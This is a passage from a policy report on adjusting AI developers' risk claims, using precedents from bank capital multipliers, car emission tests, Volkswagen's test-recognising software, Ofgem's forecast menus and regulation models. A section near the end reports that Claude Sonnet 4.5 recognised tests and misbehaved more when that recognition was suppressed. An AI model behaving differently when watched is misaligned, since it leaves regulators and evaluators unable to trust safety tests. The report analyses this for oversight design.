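The 1996 rule could give each bank its own correction because trading produces about 250 results a year, enough to tell a good model from a very bad one. Loans produce far fewer results. The median default probability in the German data was 0.38%, so a bank with 1,000 such loans would expect 3.8 defaults a year. If its estimates were a quarter too low, the true average would be 5.1. The yearly count varies by about two in either direction by chance, so a supervisor could not detect the error from one year's defaults. Defaults also bunch together in recessions, so several years of data are less informative than they look.

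Researchers detected the bias in loan ratings partly by comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower, which does not require anyone to default. An AI regulator could similarly ask several developers to assess the same model and check whether the one that built it consistently gave the most favourable assessment. This would reveal a developer's bias relative to the others, but not an error they all shared.

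A correction like the one applied to banks would suit only AI claims about frequent events, such as safeguard failures. Even in banking, a model's track record moves the multiplier only between 3 and 4. The committee had to use judgement to set the minimum of 3, which covers rare losses.

A good record can also come from easy conditions. Between 2002 and 2006, the average bank studied by Begley and colleagues had about one exception every three years, so a typical bank would have entered the financial crisis with the lowest available multiplier. A developer whose claims had held up for a series of weaker models would likewise get its smallest correction just as it released a much more capable one.

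## Corrections to car makers' fuel and emission figures

Bank supervisors can adjust a multiplier based on a bank's daily trading results. Car regulators had nothing comparable until recently. They either corrected makers' laboratory fuel-use figures by fixed percentages or didn't correct them at all, while cars and driving habits changed and makers got better at the tests.

### The American correction of 1985

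New cars in the US have carried window stickers since the late 1970s with two fuel economy figures in miles per gallon (mpg), one for city driving and one for the highway. Both came from laboratory tests. EPA's *Fuel Economy Labeling of Motor Vehicles* (2006) explains that the city test represented a commute in Los Angeles in the mid-1960s, averaging 21 mph. The highway test reached only about 60 mph. Technicians ran both at 75°F, with gentle acceleration and the air conditioning off.

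Drivers got fewer miles from a gallon than the stickers promised. EPA gathered data on actual fuel use and, from the 1985 model year, took 10% off every city result and 22% off every highway result. A car that managed 30 mpg in the city test and 40 mpg in the highway test therefore got these figures:

city: 30 × 0.90 = 27 mpg

highway: 40 × 0.78 ≈ 31 mpg

EPA then left the percentages alone for more than 20 years. Speed limits rose, traffic got worse, engines became more powerful and air conditioning spread, so the correction became too small. EPA blamed these changes for the shortfall, not makers trying to beat the test. In 2005 Congress ordered the agency to revise its method.

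From the 2008 model year, EPA added results from three more tests, which cover fast and aggressive driving, air conditioning in hot weather, and a cold start in winter. Makers that had not run all five tests on a model could at first use a formula based on the average effect:

city figure = 1 ÷ (0.003259 + 1.1805 ÷ city test result)

The formula raises the car's fuel use by about 18% and then adds a fixed amount per mile. The same car is now rated at about 23 mpg in the city instead of 27. A hybrid that scored 60 mpg in the test is rated at about 44 instead of 54. Its cut is proportionally larger because the extra fuel for things like air conditioning matters more in a car that burns little. The old percentages had therefore overstated mileage most for the cars that did best in the laboratory. Across all cars, EPA expected city figures to fall by about 12% on average and highway figures by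 8%, with cuts of 20 to 30% in the city figures of some of the most efficient models.

EPA considered road tests too variable to replace laboratory ones. Weather and traffic differ from trip to trip, whereas anyone can repeat a laboratory test. This lets buyers compare models and lets the agency check a maker's result. The new method also did not change the national fuel economy standards, so a lower figure on the sticker might reduce a maker's sales but would not make the maker miss a legal target.

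### How European figures drifted from the road

In 2009 the EU adopted limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each maker's new cars, as measured in the laboratory, with fines from 2012 for makers that exceeded them. Regulators applied no general correction for real driving. The amount of CO2 from a litre of petrol hardly varies, so a car that burns 30% more fuel than its official figure also emits about 30% more CO2.

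The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked this gap since 2012, using fuel logs that drivers post on websites, fuel-card records from company cars, and road tests by car magazines. ICCT (2016) expressed the gap as a percentage of the official figure and argued that large samples reveal a clear trend even though individual drivers vary. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) put the gap at 8% for cars from 2001 and 38% for cars from 2014. carsales' *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens* reported a later peak of 42%. The size of the gap depends on whose cars are in the sample. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) used only logs from the German website Spritmonitor.de, where most users are private drivers, and found a similarly steep rise, from 4% for 2001 to 37% for 2016.

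Drivers are unlikely to have changed their habits enough to explain the growing gap between test and road results. Tietge and colleagues attributed much of the growth to makers' increasing use of the test's tolerances. For example, before the laboratory test, a maker measured a car's air and rolling resistance by letting it coast to a stop on a track. A carefully prepared car with favourable tyres rolled further, so the laboratory equipment put less load on the engine. Some technologies also helped more in the test than on the road. A system that switches the engine off when the car stops saves a lot of fuel in a test with long periods of idling, but less on a motorway. The test also ignored air conditioning and other equipment, which added to the gap.

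If a regulator had measured the 8% gap in 2001 and added 8% to every official figure from then on, a car rated at 120 g of CO2 per km would have counted as 130 g. That correction would have been right in 2001 but much too small by 2014, when the average car with that rating emitted about 166 g on the road, 28% more than the corrected figure.

The gap grew much less in the United States than in Europe. Uwe Tietge of the ICCT, quoted in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), credited the long-standing US practice of independently testing cars already on the road. His explanation fits the European evidence on causes, since a maker gains little from preparing a special test car if someone later tests an ordinary one.

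### Software that recognised the test

Volkswagen went well beyond using tolerances. In September 2015 EPA announced that the company had installed software in diesel cars that recognised an official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for ICCT, had helped to expose the scheme by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

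No sensible default adjustment would have corrected for this. A regulator that added 40% to every reading would still have passed the cars, and one that multiplied every reading by 40 would have banned nearly every honest maker's diesels.

The EU instead began requiring a road test for nitrogen oxides in 2017, but allowed cars to emit more on the road than in the laboratory. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 mg per km. New models could at first emit 2.1 times as much on the road, or 168 mg. The EU lowered this factor to 1.43 (114 mg) from 2020, and later to 1.1. Regulators said the first factor gave makers time to adapt, and the later ones allowed for possible errors in portable instruments.

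This adjustment favours the maker. If an instrument could be wrong by 43%, a pessimistic regulator would have divided the limit by 1.43 and required a reading of 56 mg or less. But the lenient road test probably did more to counter software that recognises tests than a strict correction to the laboratory figure could have, because it measured cars on the road, where Volkswagen's had emitted too much.

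### When makers wanted a high figure

In September 2017 the EU also began replacing its laboratory test for fuel use and CO2 with a longer, faster and stricter one. For a few years, this gave makers a reason to report high emissions on the new test, because lawmakers were planning to set the 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from each maker's 2021 average under that test. Makers still gained from low results on the old test because their 2020 and 2021 targets depended on it.

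The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) warned in *Ending the cheating and collusion* that makers would test cars both ways and optimise each result for its purpose. In July 2018 the European Commission reported evidence that they were doing so. Makers' declared figures under the new test averaged 4.5% above their measured figures, and some were as much as 13% above. Some makers had also run the new test with a partly empty battery or with the stop-start system switched off, both of which increase fuel use.

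Slightly overstating baseline emissions would have made a maker's 2025 target easier to meet. If its cars actually average 120 g of CO2 per km, a 15% cut means reaching 102 g by 2025. If the maker declares 4.5% more, its baseline is 125.4 g and its target becomes 106.6 g. It then needs to cut its true emissions by only about 11%, roughly a quarter less than the intended 15%. The EU responded by basing the targets on measured figures instead of declared ones and by clarifying the test conditions.

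A regulator that assumed makers always understate emissions would have corrected these figures in the wrong direction. AI developers have a similar incentive to overstate past figures when a threshold depends on them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research compares the current pace of progress with an earlier one. If a company overstated the earlier pace by 10%, a true acceleration of 1.97 would appear as 1.79, further below the threshold of 2. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but a regulator would have to check the old figure as carefully as the new one.

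### What the fuel meters show

The new test brought official figures much closer to results on the road. ICCT (2024), an earlier report with the same title as the one by Díaz and colleagues, used logs from about 162,600 cars and found a gap of around 8% between the two for cars registered in 2018. The gap had already grown to 14% for cars registered in 2022.

Since 2021, nearly all new cars with a combustion engine in the EU have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and distance. Garages read the meters during servicing, and some cars send the data to the maker. Díaz and colleagues analysed about 7.8 million cars and found that conventional cars, including hybrids that can't plug in, used more fuel than their official figures. The gap was 18% for cars registered in 2021 and 19% for those registered in 2023. In drivers' logs, the gap was only 11 to 12% for the same years,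 probably because the logs leave out most company cars.

Even metered estimates of the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption depend on which cars supply data. For petrol cars registered in 2021, the European Commission put the gap at 23.7% in its first report on the meters. Díaz and colleagues later had data from many more of that year's cars, weighted them by sales, and found a gap of 17.8%. A regulator that had set a permanent correction from the first batch of data would have set it too high.

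The widening gap also undermines the targets. Officially, average emissions from new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that they fell by 15% on the road. Nearly all of the real reduction came from sales of electric cars. Among cars with combustion engines, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by about 1%.

EU law requires the Commission to assess by 2026 whether it could use the meters to adjust each maker's official average from 2030. Díaz and colleagues recommend starting as early as 2027 and tightening a maker's target in proportion to any growth in its gap. Like the multiplier for banks, this correction would depend on each company's own record. It would stop makers from benefiting when their gap widens, but a correction that counts only growth would leave the existing gap of 18 or 19% in place.

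### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery that the owner charges from the mains, or on petrol or diesel. Its official CO2 figure therefore depends on how much of its driving the rules assume to be electric, a share called the utility factor:

official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

The pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl (2026), in *Good on Paper*, gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on its battery and 160 g per km on petrol. Its official figure is 40 g if the rules assume that 75% of its driving is electric, and 120 g if they assume 25%. The original European assumption was far too high, averaging 84% when the cars' meters showed 27% (T&E, 2025).

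In the analysis by Díaz and colleagues, plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 3.65 times their official figure, and those registered in 2023 emitted about five times theirs. The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reports T&E's figures for 2024 as 145 g on the road and 24 g officially, compared with 138 g and 28 g a year earlier. The ratio grew partly because the official figure fell, so a multiplier of 5 based on the 2023 cars would have raised 24 g to only 120 g, below the 145 g emitted on the road. Replacing the assumed share of electric driving addresses the error more directly than a multiplier does.

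The EU planned to do that in two steps. The assumed share rises with a car's electric range, and each step lowers it for any given range. For a car with a range of 80 km that emits 160 g per km on petrol and nothing on its battery, the rules give approximately these results:

| Rule | Assumed electric share | Official CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 22 g/km |
| First correction, from 2025 | 59% | 66 g/km |
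| Second correction, due from November 2026 | 38% | 99 g/km |

Makers responded to the first correction by fitting bigger batteries. T&E's *Still smoking* found that, for upgraded models, longer electric ranges offset three-quarters of the rise in official emissions caused by the correction. T&E takes this as evidence that the correction improves cars without threatening their makers. It may, but the formula gives a car credit for its electric range regardless of how often the owner charges it. T&E also blames the widening gap before 2025 partly on a shift to heavier, more powerful cars with longer ranges and electric motors too weak for them. Only meter readings from the upgraded models can show how much of the improvement is real.

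The car industry campaigned against the second correction, including in a 2 March letter to the Commission's president, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6* (2026). On 28 November, a day before the correction was due to start, the Commission proposed postponing it to 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the postponement would apply retroactively from 29 November, and that member states or the European Parliament could still object. LeRaffl dates a vote by a committee of member states to 8 December. The Commission promises regular updates from 2030, based on real driving.

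The Commission argues that the delay gives makers time to invest and encourages longer ranges. Potter's *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030* notes that cars with ranges below 80 km do not qualify, which certainly encourages makers to reach that threshold. In the example above, a car with a range of 79 km would get an official figure of about 100 g and one with a range of 80 km would get 66 g, although both would emit almost the same amount on the road. The German research institutes Fraunhofer ISI, Öko-Institut and ifeu found that even the full set of planned corrections would not close the gap between official and on-road emissions. They estimated that suspending the corrections could add up to 25 million tonnes of CO2 in Germany alone.

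The European Commission had readings from millions of cars and still postponed the correction, which suggests that good data are not enough when a correction is expensive for an industry. The correction would have raised the emissions that count towards car makers' targets, so they had much more reason to fight it than EPA's larger correction in 2008, which changed only the figures on window stickers.

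### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI models can also behave differently when someone tests them. METR was concerned that Claude Opus 4.6 might recognise tests, and Anthropic had found that the output of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some experiments. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently under test, but a model can learn to do so in training without anyone intending it, so a developer could report the results of such tests in good faith.

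The error is as hard to bound as it was for Volkswagen's diesels. If a model behaves well in every test it recognises, a regulator can't tell from those tests how it behaves elsewhere, and so has no basis for choosing a multiplier of 2 over one of 40. With under-elicitation, by contrast, testers can often find out how much a model improves with better tools and more attempts. The nearest equivalent of the road test would be to examine a model's behaviour in ordinary use, or in tests built from real work so that the model can't easily distinguish them from ordinary use.

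The comparison is weaker for metering. A fuel meter records the quantity that the official figure predicts, for every kilometre a car drives. An AI developer can log what its model does on its own servers, but a log of a conversation doesn't show whether someone later used the answer to make a weapon. Once people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no log.

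## How an adjustment changes what developers report

A developer that knows a regulator will multiply its risk estimate can lower the estimate in advance. Banks rated the same borrowers as safer when the rating affected their capital requirements, and car makers declared higher emissions when a high baseline benefited them. An AI regulator should expect developers to respond to incentives too, and choose its adjustment accordingly.

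### When an honest report fails

Suppose the hypothetical developer's figure of 1 in 5,000 is the true risk, so its model is safe enough to release under the limit of 1 in 1,000. An adjustment factor of 10 makes the honest report fail, but the model passes if the developer reports half the true risk, 1 in 10,000.

In general, let p be the true risk, k the regulator's factor and T the limit. A report passes if it is no higher than T ÷ k, so the developer must divide the true figure by at least

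required understatement = k × p ÷ T

In the example, this is 10 × 0.2 = 2, because the true risk is 0.2 times the limit. If the result is 1 or less, an honest report passes and the developer has nothing to gain by lying.

The factor therefore gives developers whose true risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a reason to lie that they wouldn't otherwise have. It also makes lying harder for developers whose models really are too dangerous. A developer with a true risk of 1 in 500 could pass an unadjusted limit by halving its figure, but under a factor of 10 it has to divide the figure by 20. If honest experts often differ by a factor of 5, an auditor can't call a halved estimate a lie, but a figure 20 times too low should stand out.

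A developer that understates its risk by just enough to pass also cancels part of the correction. When the regulator multiplies the halved report by 10, the result is five times the true risk instead of ten. For the model with a true risk of 1 in 500, the same passing report is only half the true risk after the adjustment, so the regulator would still underestimate the risk.

Whether lying pays depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that release is worth G to the developer, that an audit exposes the understatement with probability a, and that a developer caught lying loses the release and pays a penalty F. An honest developer that fails gets nothing. Honesty then pays if

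a × F > (1 − a) × G

To deter a developer from lying to secure a release worth $100 million, the penalty must exceed $900 million if the chance of exposure is 10%, or $100 million if it is 50%. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter the lie only if exposure were about 99% certain. A European fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales, enough to deter the lie if the chance of exposure were 15%. The authorities would also have to show that the figure was an offence and not an honest mistake, which is hardest for small understatements. If a regulator can't detect that a developer has halved its figure, a bigger fine will do little to make reports more honest.

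### Claims that a regulator can check

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a much more hopeful result. They considered sellers who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can verify whatever a seller reveals. If buyers are sceptical of silence, nearly every seller ends up revealing the truth.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this prediction in a laboratory. In their game, a sender learns a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to a receiver or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a high one.

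Suppose receivers at first treat silence as average and guess 3. Senders with a 4 or a 5 do better by showing it. Then only senders with a 1, 2 or 3 stay silent, so receivers should guess 2, and a sender with a 3 does better by showing it too. That leaves only the 1s and 2s silent, so receivers should guess 1.5, and a sender with a 2 also shows it. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to show it, so a receiver who has thought this through will treat silence as a 1.

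The players did not fully reach that outcome. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. For example, if receivers guess 2 when a sender stays silent, a sender with a 1 gains by hiding it and a sender with a 2 loses nothing by doing so.

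Like a receiver who gets almost no feedback, a regulator judging catastrophic risk rarely learns what a missing result would have shown. This is a good argument for assigning a harsh preset value to evidence that a developer could have supplied but didn't, because the regulator's staff then don't have to decide how suspicious to be each time.

AI developers have withheld more than their worst news. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 transparency index on which developers averaged 40 out of 100. Six large developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for information about their models, and none adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. One explanation is that readers are too trusting, as in laboratory experiments. Another is that disclosure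 has drawbacks the game-theoretic model leaves out, such as helping competitors or people who want to misuse a model. When a developer has a legitimate reason for silence, readers can't safely assume the worst. A regulator can mostly remove that reason by accepting the evidence in confidence.

The argument fails altogether for claims that nobody can verify, because a developer with a bad model can report the same probability of catastrophe as one with a good model. If the regulator discovers that developers have been halving their figures and raises its factor from 10 to 20, the hypothetical developer needs to divide by 4 instead of 2. Eventually developers report figures just low enough to pass, and the regulator can no longer tell their models apart. A developer that keeps reporting honestly fails, even if its model is safer than some that passed. A cluster of reports just under the pass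 mark would be a warning that developers had begun aiming for it, as promoters of British public works had aimed their cost estimates at the figure needed for approval.

### Responses other than a lower number

A developer can also stop giving numbers. If a regulator multiplies a reported risk of "1 in 5,000" by 10 but has no rule for "very low", the developer can avoid the adjustment by using words. Developers already prefer words even though no regulator multiplies their numbers, so adjustments can't be the reason. Nobody has observed a default adjustment causing AI developers to switch from numbers to words, but the switch is easy to predict. A fairly simple remedy is for the regulator to publish a number for each word, set at the pessimistic end of what the word could mean. A developer that thinks its true figure is lower can then say so and defend it.

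Measuring less is more worrying, because then neither the developer nor the regulator has the information. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, according to which Japan's system of nuclear governance encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Serious safety problems persisted while the formal procedures were in order. No discount on reported figures caused this, so the case shows only that an industry with catastrophic risks can avoid finding out about safety problems.

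A badly chosen default for unmeasured risks could give developers more reason not to measure them. Suppose a regulator multiplies measured risks by 10 but assigns 1 in 1,000 to any unmeasured risk. A developer that measures a risk at 1 in 5,000 gets an adjusted figure of 1 in 500, twice as bad as if it had never looked. The default has to be worse than the adjusted result that a typical honest developer could expect from measuring. Filing test plans in advance, as drug makers do, would also stop developers from hiding that a test took place.

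Some developers already add a safety margin to their estimates, and a regulator that doesn't know this will add a second one. Suppose a developer's best estimate is 1 in 20,000 but it reports 1 in 5,000 to be safe. If the regulator multiplies the reported risk by 10, the result is 1 in 500, which fails, whereas the best estimate would have become 1 in 2,000, which passes. The developer's obvious response is to stop adding its own margin. In August, Anthropic chose "low" when it thought its arguments supported "very low", and a default adjustment could discourage such decisions. This is a prediction, and the banking evidence partly contradicts it, because many banks overstated their trading risk even though supervisors multiplied it by 3. Reporting the best estimate and the margin separately would remove the problem if the regulator applied its factor only to the best estimate. Separate reporting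 would also help under the EU Code.

Developers could also move to a more lenient country, but moving would not exempt them from a law that covers every model on sale in a market, as the EU's AI Act does. To avoid such a law, a developer would have to withhold its model from customers in that market. A developer can more easily decline the voluntary parts of a regime, as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU Code. Meta was not responding to a fixed multiplier, though, and there is no good evidence yet about how large an adjustment would have to be before a developer gave up a major market.

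### Discounts that shrink with checking

If developers tend to exaggerate claims that can't be verified and disclose information that can be, a regulator should apply a smaller adjustment to claims that someone has checked. Vishwarupe and colleagues have designed a scheme of this kind for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim in a paper, along with its scope and the material needed to evaluate it. How strong a claim they could make would depend on who could see that material.

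If the prompts, code and scoring rules are public, so that anyone can rerun the test, the claim gets full ordinary support. If publishing them would be dangerous but a confidential panel can examine them, the claim gets strong but qualified support. If even a panel can't see them, the authors may mention the claim as context but can't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

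A regulator could, for example, multiply the reported risk by 2 if the evidence is public, by 4 if a confidential panel has checked it, and by 10 otherwise. The honest developer with a risk of 1 in 5,000 would then get adjusted figures of 1 in 2,500, 1 in 1,250 and 1 in 500, respectively. It could pass by letting a panel check its evidence, which is a much better use of its effort than understating the risk.

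Some developers would try to game the categories, for instance by calling ordinary material too sensitive to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let reviewers challenge the category and let the confidential panel change it. A harder problem is that even the panel might not be allowed to see some evidence, and their own example is live tests of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction. If applied mechanically, the scheme would give the largest factor to careful tests of the most dangerous abilities. A government regulator, unlike a conference, can use reviewers with security clearance, so it has less reason to accept that nobody may see the evidence.

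Giving outsiders access doesn't by itself make a developer's claims accurate. Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview as their example because they consider its release the most cooperative disclosure available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies evaluated the model, but key sections were redacted and outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims. A regulator that applied a smaller factor merely because an outside body was involved would reward the developer even if that body hadn't been able to verify its claims.

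Graded audits would come closer to rewarding accuracy. Suppose a developer reports how often attackers get past each of 20 safeguards, and the regulator's own team tests five chosen at random. If the team gets through twice as often as the developer reported, the regulator doubles all 20 figures. If the results match, it leaves them alone. A developer that halves one figure has a 25% chance of having it tested. If it halves four, the chance that at least one is tested rises to 72%, and if it halves all 20, the audit is certain to include a false figure. Graded audits also correct honest optimism, because the adjustment depends on the size of the error, not the motive.

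The regulator has to choose the auditors, since developers competing for a smaller adjustment would look for lenient ones. It also can't generalize too far from the result, since a developer that reports accurately on attacks that take an afternoon may still be wrong about a catastrophe nobody has seen.

### Ofgem's menu of contracts

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, tried to make honest forecasting profitable without auditing every forecast. Ofgem limits what monopoly gas and electricity network companies can charge, so it needs to know how much their work will cost, which the companies know better than it does. If a company persuades Ofgem that a job will cost £120 million and then does it for £100 million, it keeps part of the difference.

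Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Framework Consultation* (2018) describes the Information Quality Incentive, under which Ofgem compared a company's cost forecast with its own estimate. A company with a low forecast got a fixed payment and kept a larger share of any saving. A company with a high forecast got a slightly larger allowance, but it kept a smaller share of any saving and got a smaller payment or a penalty. By submitting a forecast, a company in effect chose a contract from a menu.

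Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) gives the menu for the companies that run the long-distance transmission networks. The table below shows three contracts from that menu for a case in which Ofgem's own estimate is £100 million. All amounts are in millions of pounds, and the last three columns show the company's total gain or loss.

| Company's forecast | Allowance | Share of saving or overspend | Fixed payment | If cost is 100 | If cost is 110 | If cost is 120 |
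|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 2.50 | **2.50** | −2.50 | −7.50 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 47.5% | 1.19 | 2.38 | **−2.38** | −7.13 |
| 120 | 105 | 45% | −0.25 | 2.00 | −2.50 | **−7.00** |

If a company expects to spend £110 million and forecasts that amount, it gets £1.19 million and then bears 47.5% of the £7.5 million by which it exceeds its allowance, for a net loss of £2.38 million. If it forecasts £100 million or £120 million instead, it loses £2.50 million. A truthful forecast is the best choice for each of the three costs. A company that expects low costs chooses the low forecast to keep a large share of its savings, while one that expects high costs chooses the high forecast to get a bigger allowance and bear less of the overspend.

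But the reward for honesty is small. Over the whole of this menu, the loss from a wrong forecast is

loss in £ million = 0.00125 × (forecast − actual cost)²

An exaggeration of £10 million costs the company £125,000, and one of £20 million costs £500,000. The company gains more than that if its forecast even slightly influences Ofgem's own estimate. Suppose a company that expects to spend £100 million forecasts £110 million, and this raises Ofgem's estimate from £100 million to £100.3 million. Because the whole menu scales with that estimate, the company is about £30,000 better off than if it had told the truth.

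Ofgem acknowledged that the menu could work only if its estimate was entirely independent of the company's plan, and that in practice company forecasts could affect it. The menu also relied on companies caring only about maximising profit, whereas managers may be averse to risk or enjoy beating a target. Over halfway through the price controls that began in 2013, Ofgem found that companies' forecasts had been systematically higher than the costs they now expected, by more than 20% in some groups. Some of the gap may have come from genuine savings. Still, companies had received rewards for forecasts that they went on to beat easily, and Utility Week quotes Ofgem as finding it "very hard to conclude that the IQI was effective" at its main purpose.

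Ofgem considered strengthening the menu. In one illustration, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million would have lost £2 million by exaggerating, compared with £0.3 million under an existing menu. Ofgem rejected the idea for gas networks and electricity transmission in its *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019), because a stronger incentive would still have relied on an estimate that wasn't independent. It also thought companies often misunderstood the scheme.

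Its replacement gives a company a smaller share of any saving or overspend against its allowance when Ofgem can't estimate the costs independently. The share is 50% for costs that Ofgem can estimate independently, for example from past spending or competitive tenders, and 15% for the rest. (These were working assumptions in 2019.) If 60% of a company's costs are of the first kind, its overall share is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 15% = 36%. A company can raise its share by supplying independent evidence. It also pays a 10% penalty on poorly justified costs that Ofgem removes from its plan.

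Under the new rules, companies still ask for more than Ofgem thinks they need. The consultancy Oxera (2025) reports that in its latest decisions Ofgem allowed 85% of the baseline spending companies requested, almost the same as the 84% in the previous round. Six of the eight companies earned a reward for their plans. The 15% gap could reflect strict cost-cutting by Ofgem as much as inflated bids, so these figures don't show whether forecasts have become more honest.

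Like Ofgem's menu, a menu for AI would need an outcome that the regulator can observe later and an estimate that the developer hasn't influenced. Neither is available for catastrophic risk, but both can be available for attacks on safeguards. The regulator could ask a developer to forecast the share of an outside team's attacks that will succeed, and charge it in proportion to the square of its error. A developer that expects 4% then minimises its expected charge by forecasting 4%. The regulator should not also use the forecast to decide whether the model can be released, because if a forecast above 3% blocked a release worth $100 million, the developer would forecast 3% and pay the charge. The regulator should base the release decision on the outside team's result, and use the accuracy of the forecast to decide how far to trust the developer next time.

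### What models of AI regulation add

The economics paper *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) analyses AI developers who are sincere but too optimistic about risk. It assumes that a developer expects its product to do less harm to society than the rest of society expects, and that the regulator can't observe this belief. It then examines whether a tax on harm would make the developer behave well.

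Liability would not make an optimistic developer cautious enough, because the developer doesn't expect to pay much. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the developer puts its chance at 1 in 5,000 while society puts it at 1 in 1,000. If the developer has to pay for all the damage, and could, it expects to pay $200 million, while society expects $1 billion in harm. The developer will therefore release a model worth $500 million, even though society would want it held back.

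Multiplying the bill by 5 would exactly offset this developer's optimism, much as a bias correction would. But a developer that already shared society's view would then expect to pay $5 billion, and would hold back a model worth $2 billion that society wanted released. A uniform multiplier works only if developers are equally optimistic or the regulator knows how much they differ. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax set in advance can lead to the right decision about full release but may encourage too much experimentation beforehand.

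They recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either allows immediate release or requires a trial with a set number of users. After a trial, it decides whether to allow full release. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society because the regulator acts on its own beliefs and the trial's results, without needing to know what the developer thinks. The model assumes that the results are public and that withdrawing the product after the trial ends the harm. Neither assumption is safe for an AI system that recognises tests or one that people can download and keep. For a service that the developer can switch off, their finding is a fairly strong argument for testing a claim instead of discounting it.

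Guerreiro and colleagues also summarise work by Callander and Li, who found that when firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects, more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them. The regulator then becomes less likely to approve beneficial innovations. A default adjustment set for a market with two or three leading developers may therefore need revision if others catch up.

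Even a rule that firms obey can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a use such as medicine. Both invest in safety and share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

Suppose a developer and a specialist split revenue equally, each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, and each firm pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 1 unit, earning 2 and paying 1 for it. The product's safety is 2, and each firm's profit is 3. If the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety of at least 1.8, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the minimum alone. The developer's profit then rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and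 safety falls to 1.8.

The outcome improves if the regulator sets minimums for both firms. If the developer must supply 1.2 and the finished product must reach 2.4, each firm adds 1.2 and makes a profit of 3.36. Both firms are better off than without regulation because each can count on the other's investment. In Laufer and colleagues' full model, where the firms bargain over how to divide the revenue, a weak minimum for specialists alone can still backfire in a wide range of cases.

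Applying pessimistic adjustments only to hospitals or banks that use AI could produce the same result, because the developer would know that its customers had to make up any shortfall. Applying a requirement to the developer as well works in the model because the regulator can see how much safety each firm has supplied. If the regulator relies only on the developer's report, the developer can report 1.2, supply less, and leave the specialist to discover the shortfall.

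## How large an adjustment should be

Regulators in the five precedents had very different amounts of evidence when they chose the size of their adjustments. An AI regulator would have less than most of them.

| Field | Past cases | When outcomes appear | Who sets the size | How to earn a smaller adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public works | 50 projects at first, over 2,000 in a later study | After years, when the project ends | The Treasury or the department | Show that the usual causes of overruns are under control |
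| Chemicals | No reliable record of errors | After decades, if ever | EPA, or Congress for the children's factor | Supply the missing study |
| Medicines | About 16,000 approved uses in one review | During trials, before sale | FDA sets a standard of proof instead of a discount | Supply better trials |
| Banking | About 250 trading days per bank per year | The next day | The Basel Committee | Have fewer than five exceptions in a year |
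| Cars | Millions of metered cars | Within months of driving | EPA in the US, lawmakers in the EU | Run the full set of tests (US) |
| AI | Five reviews on METR's list, all of one developer | Within weeks for safeguards, perhaps never for catastrophes | The developer, under the EU Code | No rule yet |

Even good records did not fully determine how large an adjustment should be. Flyvbjerg could calculate the median overrun for railways, but officials still had to decide what chance of an overrun to accept. The Basel Committee derived its penalties for exceptions mathematically but chose the basic multiplier of 3 by judgement. Past cases can't determine the safety margin, because it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

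### Weighing the two mistakes

If underestimating a risk is nine times as costly as overestimating it by the same amount, the regulator should use the 90th percentile of its estimate, which is the value that the true risk has a 90% chance of falling below. Raising the estimate slightly from there has a 90% chance of adding one unit of cost and a 10% chance of saving nine, so the two effects balance. In general,

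percentile = cost of underestimating ÷ (cost of underestimating + cost of overestimating)

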